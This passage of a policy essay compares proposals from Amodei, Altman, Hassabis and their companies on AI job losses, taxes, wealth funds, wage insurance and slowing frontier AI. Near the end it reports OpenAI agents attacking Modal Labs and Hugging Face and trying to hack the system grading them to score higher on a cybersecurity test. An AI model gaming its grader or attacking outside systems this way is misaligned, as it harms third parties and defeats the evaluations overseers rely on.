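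Amodei was largely right about how close their positions were. Both expected workers to adapt as long as AI left them work to do, and neither relied on history to predict what would happen after that. But Amodei had a specific reason to expect trouble, that AI could take the new jobs too, whereas Hassabis left open what would happen.

His timeline has since become shorter. In the July essay he wrote that AGI was "probably only a few short years away", and in August he called it "close at hand", according to ANI's *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026). If he still thinks the usual pattern of job creation is reliable only until AGI, it may stop being reliable considerably sooner than his January remarks suggested. He also wrote in July that AI's impact might be ten times that of the Industrial Revolution, at ten times the speed. That would mean a hundred times as much change each year, which fits badly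 with the "normal evolution" in jobs he described at Davos.

In an interview recorded at the same Davos meeting, Hassabis said that a "new golden era of discovery" would arrive in 10 to 15 years. Fortune's headline described a renaissance "after a 10- or 15-year shakeout", which sounds like a forecast of a hard decade for workers, but his quoted words don't support that. The disruption he described was mainly to Google, which had to risk damaging its own search business before a competitor did. The phrase "turbulent transition period" is Lichtenberg's.

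### Why he finds purpose the harder problem

At Davos, Hassabis said that questions of meaning and purpose kept him up at night. He said that people get more from their jobs than money, and that the economic side "may be easier to solve, strangely" than the question of what would happen to the human condition.

He did not explain why, but presumably it is because people have to find a purpose for themselves, whereas a government can pay everyone an income, and even a modest income buys a lot if most goods are cheap.

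This is a good argument about the kind of solution each problem needs, but it may underestimate how hard distribution is. Even if a fair division of the wealth is quite simple to work out, getting the people who hold it to accept that division could be extremely difficult, as Hassabis's own doubt about institutions suggests. The problems of distribution and meaning may also overlap, since having a say in how their town or country is run helps give many people a purpose.

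Hassabis was nevertheless optimistic that people would find new sources of meaning. He said they already do many things without much economic reason, "from extreme sports to art", and might develop more sophisticated versions of these. He also expected exploring the stars to give people purpose. It is unclear how many people such pursuits could satisfy, as it is with Amodei's examples of playing chess and climbing mountains.

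Science, Hassabis's own vocation, is a harder case than art or sport. In a conversation with Manyika published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, he said nothing was more thrilling than discovering something new "for the very first time". Scientists would lose that thrill if a machine made the discovery before them, whereas a climber can still enjoy a mountain that thousands of others have climbed. At Davos he said that AI still lacked the highest form of scientific creativity, coming up with the question or the theory in the first place. That leaves scientists an important role for now, though he thought AI would probably acquire this ability too.

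The hosts of a Stanford podcast raised a more everyday concern when they introduced an interview with Hassabis in June 2026. They explained that he had helped to show in 2007 that people with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, struggle to imagine rich new scenes as well as to remember their past (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). One of the hosts, Jennifer Aaker, asked what would happen to human imagination if AI did more of people's planning and remembering. The research cannot answer her question, because brain damage is very different from lack of practice. But the question is close to Altman's worry about young people who consult ChatGPT on every decision, and it concerns human agency more directly than Hassabis's remarks about art and sport do.

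### Public fears and public influence

Minton Beddoes also asked about a popular backlash. Hassabis called people's worries about jobs and livelihoods "reasonable" and said the industry should produce more "unequivocal goods" like AlphaFold. Teslo (2026), in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*, doubts that this would work. She thinks people mainly fear losing their agency and purpose, and that a cure for cancer would restore neither. She begins with a poll in which Americans seemed more hostile to building data centres than to building nuclear power plants. Opponents usually complain about water and electricity, so the link to agency and purpose is her interpretation. Hassabis partly shares her concern, since he says purpose is what keeps him awake.

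Hassabis does not mention the bargaining power that ordinary people's work gives them with employers or governments, either in the Davos discussion of jobs and wealth or in the July essay. He wants every part of society to help define what comes next, but he doesn't say how people would keep their influence if the economy no longer needed their work.

In September 2026 Hassabis, Manyika and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI. In their launch essay, they wrote that society needs broad debate to reach a consensus on how to respond (quoted in Curi, 2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*). The dangers they named were cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control over self-improving AI, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026).

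Other writers at the DeepMind Institute took up the questions about society that Hassabis had left open in July. Cave (2026) argued in *Principles for a New Utopianism* that people must decide which transformations they want from AGI. Jacobs and Imas (2026) judged economic policies in *Economic Policy for AGI* partly by their effects on agency and "democratic empowerment". This comes much closer to the problem of leverage than anything in Hassabis's essay. Jacobs and Imas are economists at Google DeepMind, but the institute presents its essays as their authors' ideas, so this essay is not evidence that Hassabis shares their concern with democratic power.

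## What they proposed for lost jobs and income

In a July 2026 essay, Hassabis asked which economic models would help everyone thrive once scarcity ends. He proposed no tax, payment or fund there or in his remarks at Davos. Amodei and Altman have suggested ways to replace lost income, though the most detailed proposals come from their companies.

### Amodei's tax on AI use

In his May 2025 interview with Axios, Amodei suggested a 3% tax on the revenue AI companies earn when people use their models. According to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, he admitted that the tax was not in his own economic interest but called it "a reasonable solution". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO predicts 20% unemployment from AI* and *Tax the Bots*, by the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang, also attribute the tax to him. Yang would like to spend the money on a universal basic income, a regular payment to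 everyone.

This tax on revenue works differently from a fixed charge per token, though many people call it a token tax. If the price of a token falls by 90% and customers use ten times as many, a tax on revenue raises the same amount, while a fixed charge raises ten times as much. The Democratic congressman Greg Casar wants to tax both tokens and the computing power behind them, because companies could otherwise change how they count tokens.

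A 3% tax would raise little compared with the income at stake. In Amodei's January 2026 scenario, AI brings in $3 trillion a year in revenue for work that would cost $15 trillion if people did it. The tax would raise $90 billion, or 0.6% of that $15 trillion. Even if the US government collected all of it and divided it among the country's roughly 270 million adults, each would get about $330 a year. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has proposed a 10% charge, which would give each adult about $1,100 in the same scenario. Fortune (2026) reported in September that his company was willing to pay it, and that Bill Gates also wanted to tax tokens and robots.

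Anthropic has been more cautious about taxing AI than Amodei was. In October 2025, its *Preparing for AI's economic impact* listed taxes on tokens or computing among nine groups of ideas, most of them from outside experts. The company said such taxes deserved "serious study", even though they would reduce its own profits, but added that the ideas did not necessarily represent its positions. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that a basic income might become necessary if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income*, he suggested paying for it by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains, the profits from selling shares and other assets.

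### Five ways to "buy time"

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei proposed five defences against job displacement. The first was better data, because official statistics are too slow and too coarse to show which jobs AI is taking. Anthropic publishes an Economic Index based on how people use Claude. Governments would still need to act on the data, but without it they could easily help the wrong workers or act a year too late.

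Amodei also wanted AI companies to steer their customers towards "innovation", which he defined as doing more with the same number of people, and away from "cost savings", doing the same with fewer. A firm whose ten programmers become twice as productive can dismiss five of them or produce twice as much software. He acknowledged that Anthropic could do little to influence this choice, writing that the market would produce both outcomes and that any competitive AI company would have to serve some of both (quoted in Fortune, 2026). An employer whose customers don't want twice as much software will probably cut staff whatever its AI supplier advises.

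His next defence was for companies to look after their own employees. In the short term, he thought they should find creative ways to reassign people. A longer extract in Fortune (2026) also mentions this obligation. In the long term, he thought very rich companies might keep paying people whose work no longer had economic value in the usual sense. Such generosity would be hard to sustain under competition, because a company paying 1,000 unneeded employees $80,000 each would spend $80 million a year that a new competitor would not. It also wouldn't help someone whose employer had already gone out of business because an AI start-up took its customers.

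Amodei's remaining defences were philanthropy and progressive taxation. He criticised wealthy people, especially in technology, for adopting the cynical view that philanthropy is always fraudulent or useless. He thought the inequality he expected would morally justify higher taxes, either in general or on AI companies in particular. He also warned billionaires that they would eventually get a badly designed tax if they did not support a well-designed one.

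Amodei wrote that steering customers towards innovation "may buy us some time", and he ended the list by describing all five defences that way. He hoped AI would later help people restructure the economy so that it worked for everyone. He expected AI to be able to do everything eventually, so the five defences were his plan for the transition, and he had no settled plan for what would follow.

### Anthropic's three levels of unemployment

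Anthropic (2026) turned some of these ideas into proposals for the US government in June. The framework's first proposals are better statistics, a small government unit to track AI's effects, and modern computer systems for unemployment insurance. Many states took months to extend benefits during the pandemic because their systems were old. The other measures depend mainly on the unemployment rate.

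| Unemployment | Main proposal | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| About 5%, with rapid changes beneath the surface | Investment accounts, eventually for every American, which could hold shares in AI companies | Wage insurance; easier entry to licensed occupations; tax credits for firms that keep and redeploy staff; training grants; better job matching |
| About 10% | Unemployment insurance that automatically lasts longer | Help for the hardest-hit industries; monthly payments to people who have run out of benefits or cannot find a first job; rules and incentives to slow displacement |
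| Above historical peaks | Lasting income support that gradually moves towards the same basic amount for everyone | New taxes; possibly a basic income, a public wealth fund or shares for workers; more public spending on work such as care and teaching |

Unemployment was 4.3% when the framework appeared (Fortune, 2026), so Anthropic was in effect proposing the first group of measures for immediate use. The investment accounts would do the least for anyone who lost a job soon. At an assumed 7% annual return, $1,000 grows to about $1,400 in five years and $15,000 in forty. Anthropic accepts that the accounts would not cushion near-term job losses, and wants to start them early because they take so long to grow.

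The company is fairly open about the weak evidence for some of its proposals. Tax credits for keeping staff can preserve jobs in a crisis, but they can also keep unproductive firms in business, and firms may claim them fraudulently. Traditional government retraining has had mixed results, while shorter courses linked to particular employers have raised participants' pay substantially. The case for longer unemployment benefits is stronger. Extensions after the 2008 financial crisis and during the pandemic helped families keep up essential spending and did little to discourage people from looking for work.

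At 10% unemployment, Anthropic would also support regulation to make firms displace workers more slowly. It thinks the rules must apply to every firm in a field, because a company that holds back alone loses customers to those that don't. Such rules are more realistic than asking companies to choose innovation voluntarily. But the framework does not describe how a regulator would tell AI-related redundancies from ordinary ones, or how it would deal with new firms that never hire the workers.

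The unemployment rate is also an awkward trigger because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Suppose 17 million people are unemployed in a labour force of 170 million, a rate of 10%. If five million of them stop looking, the rate falls to about 7% (12 million out of 165 million), although nobody has found a job. Anthropic wants governments to watch wages, labour-force participation and the labour share as well, but it doesn't specify trigger levels for them.

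The third level has no numerical threshold. US unemployment reached roughly 25% in 1933, so even the 20% that Amodei warned of in 2025 might not exceed the historical peak. The country could reach that rate and still not clearly qualify for the strongest measures.

Anthropic writes that it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that level. It lists possible taxes on capital gains, consumption and AI use, and ways to share the proceeds, including a basic income. This caution is reasonable because nobody has seen such an economy, but it leaves the framework least specific about the outcome that Amodei has done most to publicise. Some of the earlier measures might become unhelpful, because they tie income more closely to having a job when fewer jobs exist.

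Anthropic promised $200 million for research into such policies and $150 million for a fellowship to help people early in their careers bring AI's benefits to communities across America. It also said it was willing to help pay for the measures it recommends. The $350 million is a large sum for research but comes to only about $1.30 per American adult.

### What wage insurance would pay

Wage insurance makes up some or all of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. Anthropic does not specify how much of the difference it should cover. For example, if an analyst loses a job paying $80,000 and finds one paying $55,000, insurance that covers half the difference for two years would pay her $12,500 a year, bringing her income to $67,500 before tax. When the payments stop, her income would fall back to $55,000 unless she has had a pay rise.

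A cap on the payments could matter more than the percentage. An earlier US scheme for workers over 50 who lost their jobs to foreign competition also paid half the difference, but no more than $10,000 over two years. Under that cap, the analyst would get only $5,000 a year, a fifth of the pay she lost.

According to Anthropic, US evidence suggests that wage insurance can pay for itself by getting people back to work sooner, though studies in Canada and Germany found less encouraging results. If the analyst takes the new job six months earlier because of the insurance, the government saves $10,400 in unemployment benefit, at $400 a week, and collects about $4,200 in payroll taxes on the extra $27,500 she earns. The total of $14,600 is more than the capped payments of $10,000, but less than the $25,000 she would receive without the cap. The scheme would also pay people who would have taken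 their new jobs just as quickly without it, which makes it harder to break even.

Wage insurance therefore suits a period when people who lose good jobs to AI can still find lower-paid ones. It pays nothing to someone who can't find a job, and it can't protect the analyst for long if AI keeps pushing her pay down.

### OpenAI's industrial policy

OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a 13-page paper with no individual authors listed, in April. Altman promoted it in an interview with Axios. In *Sam Altman’s big pitch to fix the big AI mess*, Angelo (2026) reports that Altman described a conversation with a senior Republican who feared that capital would have "way too much leverage".

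OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and offers them as a starting point for others to develop or reject. It promised research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for its models. By June, it had received more than 400 responses.

The most ambitious idea is a public wealth fund, a publicly owned fund that would invest in AI companies and other firms that use AI. Its returns would go to citizens, possibly as direct payments to everyone. OpenAI favours creating the fund but leaves policymakers and AI companies to decide together how to finance it. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, recalls a much more specific plan that Altman once proposed, which was to tax companies above a certain size at 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares. A fund that kept all those shares would own roughly a tenth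 of each company after four years.

OpenAI words its tax proposals more tentatively, saying that policymakers "could" rely more on taxes on large capital gains, corporate income or lasting profits from AI, and could explore "taxes related to automated labor". Its reasoning is similar to Anthropic's. Much of America's social security is funded by payroll taxes on wages, which would bring in less money if income moved from workers to owners, just as more people needed support.

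If displacement becomes severe, OpenAI wants more flexible unemployment benefits, rapid cash payments and training vouchers. These would start automatically when certain indicators crossed a threshold and stop when conditions improved. Without an automatic start, Congress might spend months arguing while families used up their savings. Anthropic's framework is more developed on this point because it suggests which unemployment rates should trigger which kind of help.

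The most concrete proposal, from OpenAI, is a trial of a 32-hour or four-day week without a pay cut, described in The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*. If output held up, employers would make the change permanent. People would have to produce 25% more per hour to get as much done in 32 hours as in 40. If AI made that possible, a firm that kept its 40-hour week could produce the same amount with a fifth fewer workers, so a shorter week could save those jobs. But if AI made everyone ten times as productive and demand stayed the same, the week would have to shrink to four hours to keep everyone employed. Three months after OpenAI proposed the trials, Altman said AI would never lead to a shorter working week, so it would be risky to treat the company's paper as his own plan.

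OpenAI also compares access to AI with literacy and electricity, and wants everyone to have a free or cheap basic version. It suggests small grants, model contracts and shared office services to help people start businesses. Employees would have a formal role in deciding how their workplace uses AI, and employers would put some of their savings into pensions, healthcare and childcare. For displaced workers, OpenAI proposes routes into jobs such as childcare and nursing, and a "family benefit" for people who look after relatives.

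Anthropic would also expand paid care work if unemployment became extreme, and both companies expect people to remain valuable in that work. These jobs would probably need public money to pay well. If millions of displaced office workers competed for existing childcare jobs, they could push down current workers' wages.

### What a public fund would pay

A second illustration shows how large a wealth fund would have to be. Suppose it owned 10% of AI-related firms worth $30 trillion, the value in Amodei's scenario, and paid out 4% of its holdings each year. With 270 million US adults, each would receive

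10% × $30 trillion × 4% ÷ 270 million ≈ $444 a year,

or $37 a month. This would be useful, but it is less than 1% of the $55,000 salary in the previous example. The table shows what larger payments would require. Ten million is roughly the number of extra unemployed people it would take to raise US unemployment from 4.3% to 10%.

| Yearly payment | Yearly cost | Share of the firms needed at a 4% payout | Payout needed from a 10% share |
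|---|---|---|---|
| $444 to every adult | $120 billion | 10% | 4% |
| $1,200 to every adult | $324 billion | 27% | 11% |
| $55,000 to ten million displaced workers | $550 billion | 46% | 18% |
| $55,000 to every adult | $14.85 trillion | More than 12 times the whole | 495% |

Alaska's Permanent Fund is paying each eligible resident $1,200 in 2026. The fund has built up $91 billion from the state's oil revenue since 1976, according to *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026). Alaska can pay more than the imaginary AI fund because it shares the money among well under a million people.

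Even if the public owned all $30 trillion, a 4% payout would give each adult only about $4,400. To pay each adult $55,000, the firms would have to be worth about $370 trillion and belong entirely to the public. A fund could do much more for displaced workers if it paid only them, but someone would have to decide whose job AI had taken. The fund would also no longer give every citizen a share, which is one of its main attractions.

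The shares OpenAI might contribute are much smaller. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* says the company discussed giving 1% to 5% of its stock to start the fund. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, cites a Financial Times report that Altman was suggesting a 5% contribution from each leading AI company. These are reports of private discussions, and the April paper contains no such offer. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, values OpenAI at about $850 billion. A 5% stake would be worth $42.5 billion, and a 4% payout from it would give each adult $6.30 a year.

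Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax that would take half the stock of each company with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). LPE Project, a left-wing law and economics publication, values the total stake at about $7 trillion. At a 4% payout, that would give each adult about $1,040 a year, close to the dividend Alaska pays its residents. Schena mentions a June survey in which about seven in ten Americans supported such a stock transfer.

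The fund might also have to sell shares to raise the 4%, because many growing companies spend their money on expansion instead of paying dividends. If it sold 4% a year and the remaining shares did not rise in value, it would have about two-thirds of them left after ten years. LPE Project considers regular sales an advantage of Sanders's plan, since the public could raise money and still own a large enough stake to influence the companies.

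A fund that owns shares in AI companies would be worth most if AI became very profitable, which is also when displaced workers would probably need the most help. If AI disappointed investors, the fund would shrink, but people would be more likely to keep their jobs. The fund could still fall short when workers needed it, because competition could pass most of AI's benefits to customers and leave the companies that make it with little profit. OpenAI's plan to invest in companies that use AI as well as those that make it would reduce this risk.

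### Would the taxes do more harm than good?

Nicastro (2026), in *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI*, published by the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the taxes OpenAI proposes would damage the innovation meant to pay for the rest of its plan. He cites research published by the Cato Institute that links higher corporate taxes with less research spending and fewer patents. He adds that higher capital gains taxes discourage investment in start-ups. He likes some of OpenAI's proposals, including benefits that workers can keep when they change jobs, help with business paperwork, and more energy infrastructure.

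He is right that the taxes have a cost, but as Amodei argued in January, that cost would matter less if AI raised growth to 10% a year or more. Taxing "sustained" AI profits, as OpenAI suggested, might also discourage less investment than taxing every new company, though a firm with lasting profits could lobby hard over what counts as "sustained".

Nicastro also doubts that the government should manage a fund. State and local pension plans owe $1.48 trillion more than they can cover, and the social security trust fund is running out of money. Pension plans got into trouble by promising fixed benefits, and a wealth fund would avoid that mistake if it paid out only what it earned. Alaska's fund, which has lasted for half a century, gives another reason for doubt. It now also supports the state budget, and its yearly payment to residents fell from more than $3,200 in 2022 to $1,200 in 2026.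 Citizens of a country with such a fund could not rely on the dividend as they would on a secure salary.

Nicastro quotes Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute, who wants the government to rethink existing safety-net programmes instead of attaching AI to them. Anthropic partly agrees, since it wants to replace outdated systems before expanding benefits. But a family that has lost its main income may need help before Congress finishes designing a new programme, and unemployment insurance can already reach many such families.

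The Tax Foundation objects more narrowly to taxes on AI use, arguing in Fortune (2026) that taxing tokens or computing penalises firms for adopting a useful technology. Governments have generally moved towards taxing broad categories such as income and consumption, and a tax on one technology would reverse that. Loudoun County in Virginia already raises enough property tax from data centres that it lowered residents' tax burden in 2025.

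An example suggests that the Tax Foundation has a good case on revenue. Suppose an employer replaces an employee earning $80,000 with AI that costs a fifth of that salary, the ratio in Amodei's scenario. The employer and employee together paid about $12,200 in payroll taxes on the salary. A 3% tax on the $16,000 the employer now spends on AI would raise only $480, and Weinberg's 10% would raise $1,600. But the employer saves about $70,000. If it keeps that as profit and pays the 21% federal corporate rate, the government gets nearly $15,000.

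That would more than replace the payroll taxes, but not the employee's income tax as well. If competition forced the employer to lower its prices, the profit would disappear, and so would the corporate tax on it. A tax on consumption could then recover some of the money when customers spent what the lower prices had saved them. For similar reasons, Anthropic included a value-added tax, a consumption tax common outside the United States, among its nine ideas. Consumption taxes usually weigh more heavily on poorer people, who spend a larger share of their income, so the government would have to spend the proceeds mainly on them to make the result fair.

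The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, whose work Anthropic summarises, think the right tax may change over time. While people still buy most of what the economy produces, governments can tax the tokens sold to them. If AI systems eventually used most of the economy's resources, there might be little human consumption or wage income left to tax. A tax on computing could then become the best remaining source of revenue, though they accept that it would reduce investment.

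Casar favours a tax on AI use for another reason, which is that its revenue would grow as AI spread and displaced more people. He would spend the money on public jobs, modelled on the large employment programmes of the 1930s. These jobs would preserve the routine and the sense of being needed that people get from work. The programme's success would depend on whether the jobs were useful. A tutor or home carer paid by the government can see whom the work helps, but someone paid to do a task a machine could finish in seconds might feel humiliated.

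### Are the proposals serious enough?

Critics on the left are more likely to think the companies have offered too little. In Prospect, the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman points out that American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024. Replacing even a small part of that could cost more than an AI fund earned. He suggests that the fund may be a way to fend off regulation, or "maybe even" a bribe.

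The illustration above supports him on the numbers, since a fund that owned 10% of the $30 trillion would pay out the equivalent of 1% of what workers earned in 2024. But neither company presents a fund as the only source of support, and ordinary taxation could raise much more. Paying ten million displaced workers $55,000 each would cost about 1.8% of today's US GDP, and an economy growing at 10% would add more than five times that amount in a year. Paying every adult $55,000 would take about half of GDP, so a basic income at the level of a decent salary would have to wait until the economy was much larger or goods much cheaper.

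Judging by these sums, paying for a large but limited wave of unemployment is mainly a political problem. The country could afford it if those who gained from AI agreed to pay, or if voters could make them. The measures leave open whether people who depended on such payments would keep that political influence.

Critics questioned OpenAI's motives as much as its sums. Fortune (2026) reported that many readers questioned how far to trust the company's words, and its headline cited critics who called the ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, saw the paper as a kind of advertisement, published while OpenAI faced stronger competition and was preparing to sell shares to the public. In his view, it let the company pose again as the responsible guide to a superintelligence that had not arrived.

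These critics can point to the paper's wording. OpenAI gives no tax rate, no size for the fund and no date by which it would contribute anything. Saying that policymakers "could" consider a tax carries little risk for OpenAI, because it does not commit the company to supporting any actual bill. OpenAI does admit that AI's gains might become concentrated in "a small number of firms like OpenAI". Companies rarely volunteer such a thing, but the admission does not require the company to give anything up.

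Gardels is more sympathetic. He accepts that readers should suspect self-interest, but finds the paper more comprehensive than anything American politicians had produced at that point. That is a fair defence of publishing early ideas in April, but it became weaker over the summer, when Sanders and others put forward proposals with specific percentages. By then OpenAI could have shown it was serious by publicly backing a tax on itself at a stated rate, as Amodei had done in 2025.

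Schena's doubts would apply even to a sincere proposal. Someone would have to decide which companies the fund owned, how it obtained their shares, and what happened if the shares collapsed in value. The US government had already spent $27 billion on stakes in private companies since January 2025, but the income goes to the government, and no rule requires it to help displaced workers. A public stake in OpenAI could work the same way, so citizens would own part of the company but receive nothing from it.

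In the table, "possible" means that the person or company named the measure as an option without recommending it.

| Measure | Who backs it | Who pays | What people get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% tax on AI revenue | Amodei; a tax on AI use is possible for Anthropic | AI companies, and probably their customers | Income |
| Using AI to do more with the same staff | Amodei, Anthropic | Employers, who give up some savings | Work |
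| Keeping, reassigning or retraining employees | Amodei, Anthropic, OpenAI | Employers, with help from taxpayers | Work |
| Philanthropy | Amodei, OpenAI | Wealthy people and AI companies | Income or services |
| Higher taxes on the rich or on capital | Amodei; possible for Anthropic and OpenAI | High earners, investors and companies | Income, through public spending |
| Investment accounts for everyone | Anthropic | The federal government, perhaps with shares from AI companies | Ownership |
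| Wage insurance | Anthropic | The federal government | Income, for people who take a new job |
| Automatic unemployment support | Anthropic, OpenAI | Government | Income |
| Trials of a 32-hour week at full pay | OpenAI | Employers | Work, with more free time |
| More jobs in care and education | OpenAI; Anthropic at extreme unemployment | Mostly taxpayers | Work |
| Cheap or free access to AI | Altman, OpenAI | Undecided | Tools for finding or creating work |
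| Public wealth fund | OpenAI; possible for Anthropic | Undecided, perhaps AI companies through shares | Ownership and some income |
| Universal basic income | Possible for Amodei and Anthropic | AI companies, investors or consumers, through taxes | Income |

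## What they proposed for political power and the pace of AI

Taxes and funds can support displaced workers only while those workers have enough political influence to keep those policies in place. Amodei has made most of the proposals that directly address political power. In his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for new limits on how governments may use AI. That autumn, he also called for AI companies to slow down.

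### Limits on governments

Amodei fears that AI could give someone enormous power before courts, legislators or voters have time to react. Two of his proposals concern fully autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human deciding each time. He wants these weapons, and any system that coordinates them, to be subject to court orders, legislation and oversight by senior humans. A legal panel or the courts might hold an off switch, or developers might train the systems to seek out legitimate authority and respond to it. He would also ban the use of these weapons inside the United States, by the police as well as the military, though he accepts that a democracy may need them against a foreign invader.

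An off switch works only if the people holding it are independent of the government and dare to use it. Legitimate authority would be hardest for a trained weapon to recognise in a constitutional crisis, when two sides might both claim to be the lawful government. The ban is simpler, and it would protect some of people's leverage because the government would still need human police and soldiers at home. The protection is narrow, because a government could still neglect people it had no need to coerce.

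Amodei also wants to close a loophole that lets US agencies buy data people have shared with private companies, such as internet providers, and analyse it in bulk. The loophole is older than AI, but a shortage of staff used to limit the harm. If an analyst needed ten minutes to read one person's records, reading those of a million people would take more than 80 years of full-time work. AI removes that limit, so protecting privacy now requires a law.

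His most original proposal is a right to AI advice. Anyone facing a lawsuit, a penalty or similar action by the government would have access to AI at least as capable as whatever the government may use in that action. He suggests basing this right on existing guarantees such as due process or the Sixth Amendment right to a lawyer. A restaurant owner disputing a fine could check the agency's reasoning with an equally good model. But the agency might run a thousand copies of the model for a week, while the owner could afford one copy for an hour. The agency might also use its best systems to choose whom to investigate, before the right applied.

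The idea is still valuable because it would give citizens some protection even if no one needed their work. But it would mainly help them enforce rights they already had, and they would need other kinds of influence to win new ones.

### Checks on AI companies

Amodei does not think AI can safely be left entirely to companies either. He wants AI companies to have more separation of powers than private firms usually have, and gives Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as an example. In 2023, Anthropic said that trustees with no financial stake in the company would eventually choose a majority of its directors, but that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. That power would be useful if the trust worked badly, but shareholders might also use it when the trust was working well and costing them money. Amodei wants the industry to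 explore mechanisms that "go further", though he does not describe any.

The trust gives the public no vote. Altman promises more in *Our principles* (April 2026), which says he wants democratic processes to shape key decisions about AI. He does not say which decisions are key, who would take part or whether OpenAI would have to accept a result it disliked. OpenAI could claim to keep this promise by obeying the laws that elected politicians pass, as it must anyway. The statement's most definite commitment is that the company will be transparent about when, how and why its principles change.

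OpenAI (2026) repeated the principles in its June policy agenda and said they shape how it engages in public policy, so it is fair to judge the company's political activity by them. The Decoder asked how democratic decision-making was supposed to work when AI labs were putting millions into super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections.

Altman also expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious "alignment, safety, or societal problems before proceeding further". Mass unemployment is a societal problem, so OpenAI could in principle hold back a model because of its effect on jobs. But he didn't say how to decide when such a period should begin or end.

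### From "untenable" to "we must slow the pace"

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called the idea of substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company held back, others would build the same systems almost as quickly, and that if all the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on. On 12 September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

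Amodei had moved towards this position over the summer. An essay by the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, had raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause (discussed in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). In June Amodei wrote that governments should test advanced AI much as they test aircraft, but that they might soon have to treat it more like nuclear material. At the end of July he signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement in which more than 1,200 AI company employees asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026).

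Amodei gave two reasons for going further in September. Since about the summer, AI had been improving much faster, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Amodei thought that, left unchecked, this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

Amodei's other reason was an incident involving OpenAI's agents. They attacked Modal Labs and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but he worried that within 6–12 months a similar swarm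 could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He told every leading AI company to act as if the incident had happened to it, and acknowledged that Anthropic had had similar, less severe ones.

Public pressure may also have affected the timing. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) begins with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. In a post viewed more than 170 million times, Coxon wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Amodei does not count the resignation among the things that convinced him.

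He had not supported earlier calls for a pause because, he writes, nobody in 2023 knew what to do with the extra time. Models were too weak to show the faults researchers wanted to study, and he compares studying them to trying to learn about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can investigate these problems directly. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

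His January objection about competitors still applies, and his three-step plan is largely meant to address it. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check whether the companies were keeping their commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China.

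A slowdown of a year or two would be hard to achieve without the last step. Amodei says US laboratories are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of China, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). If only the democracies slowed down, an extra year could erase that lead. His proposal therefore depends on China slowing down too, or on chip export controls holding it back.

### A speed limit for AI that builds AI

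In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei outlined a law based on five principles. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new model or using one internally, and give outside evaluators access to their work. The government or licensed testers could block both releases and internal training. A company could not train or release a model above certain capability levels unless its safety and security had improved to match. The remaining principle, which Parekh considers the most notable, would make a company wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.

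Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work. The table shows how a fixed wait would affect the time between models, using invented development times and assuming no other progress during the wait.

| Time to build the next model | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
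|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 194 days (8% longer) | 240 days (33% longer) | 270 days (50% longer) |
| 60 days | 74 days (23% longer) | 120 days (twice as long) | 150 days (2.5 times as long) |
| 20 days | 34 days (70% longer) | 80 days (4 times as long) | 110 days (5.5 times as long) |

The rule would have little effect while development is slow but a large one if recursive self-improvement greatly sped it up, which is when Amodei most wants more time. With a 60-day wait, new generations would arrive at least 60 days apart. The true delays would be shorter than those in the table because researchers could keep working with the previous model. Companies might also dispute whether a model was "significantly" more capable and so had to wait.

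At the same time, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November until at least January, a delay of six weeks or more. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better systems for detecting misuse, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei calls these measures experiments and does not promise to make them permanent.

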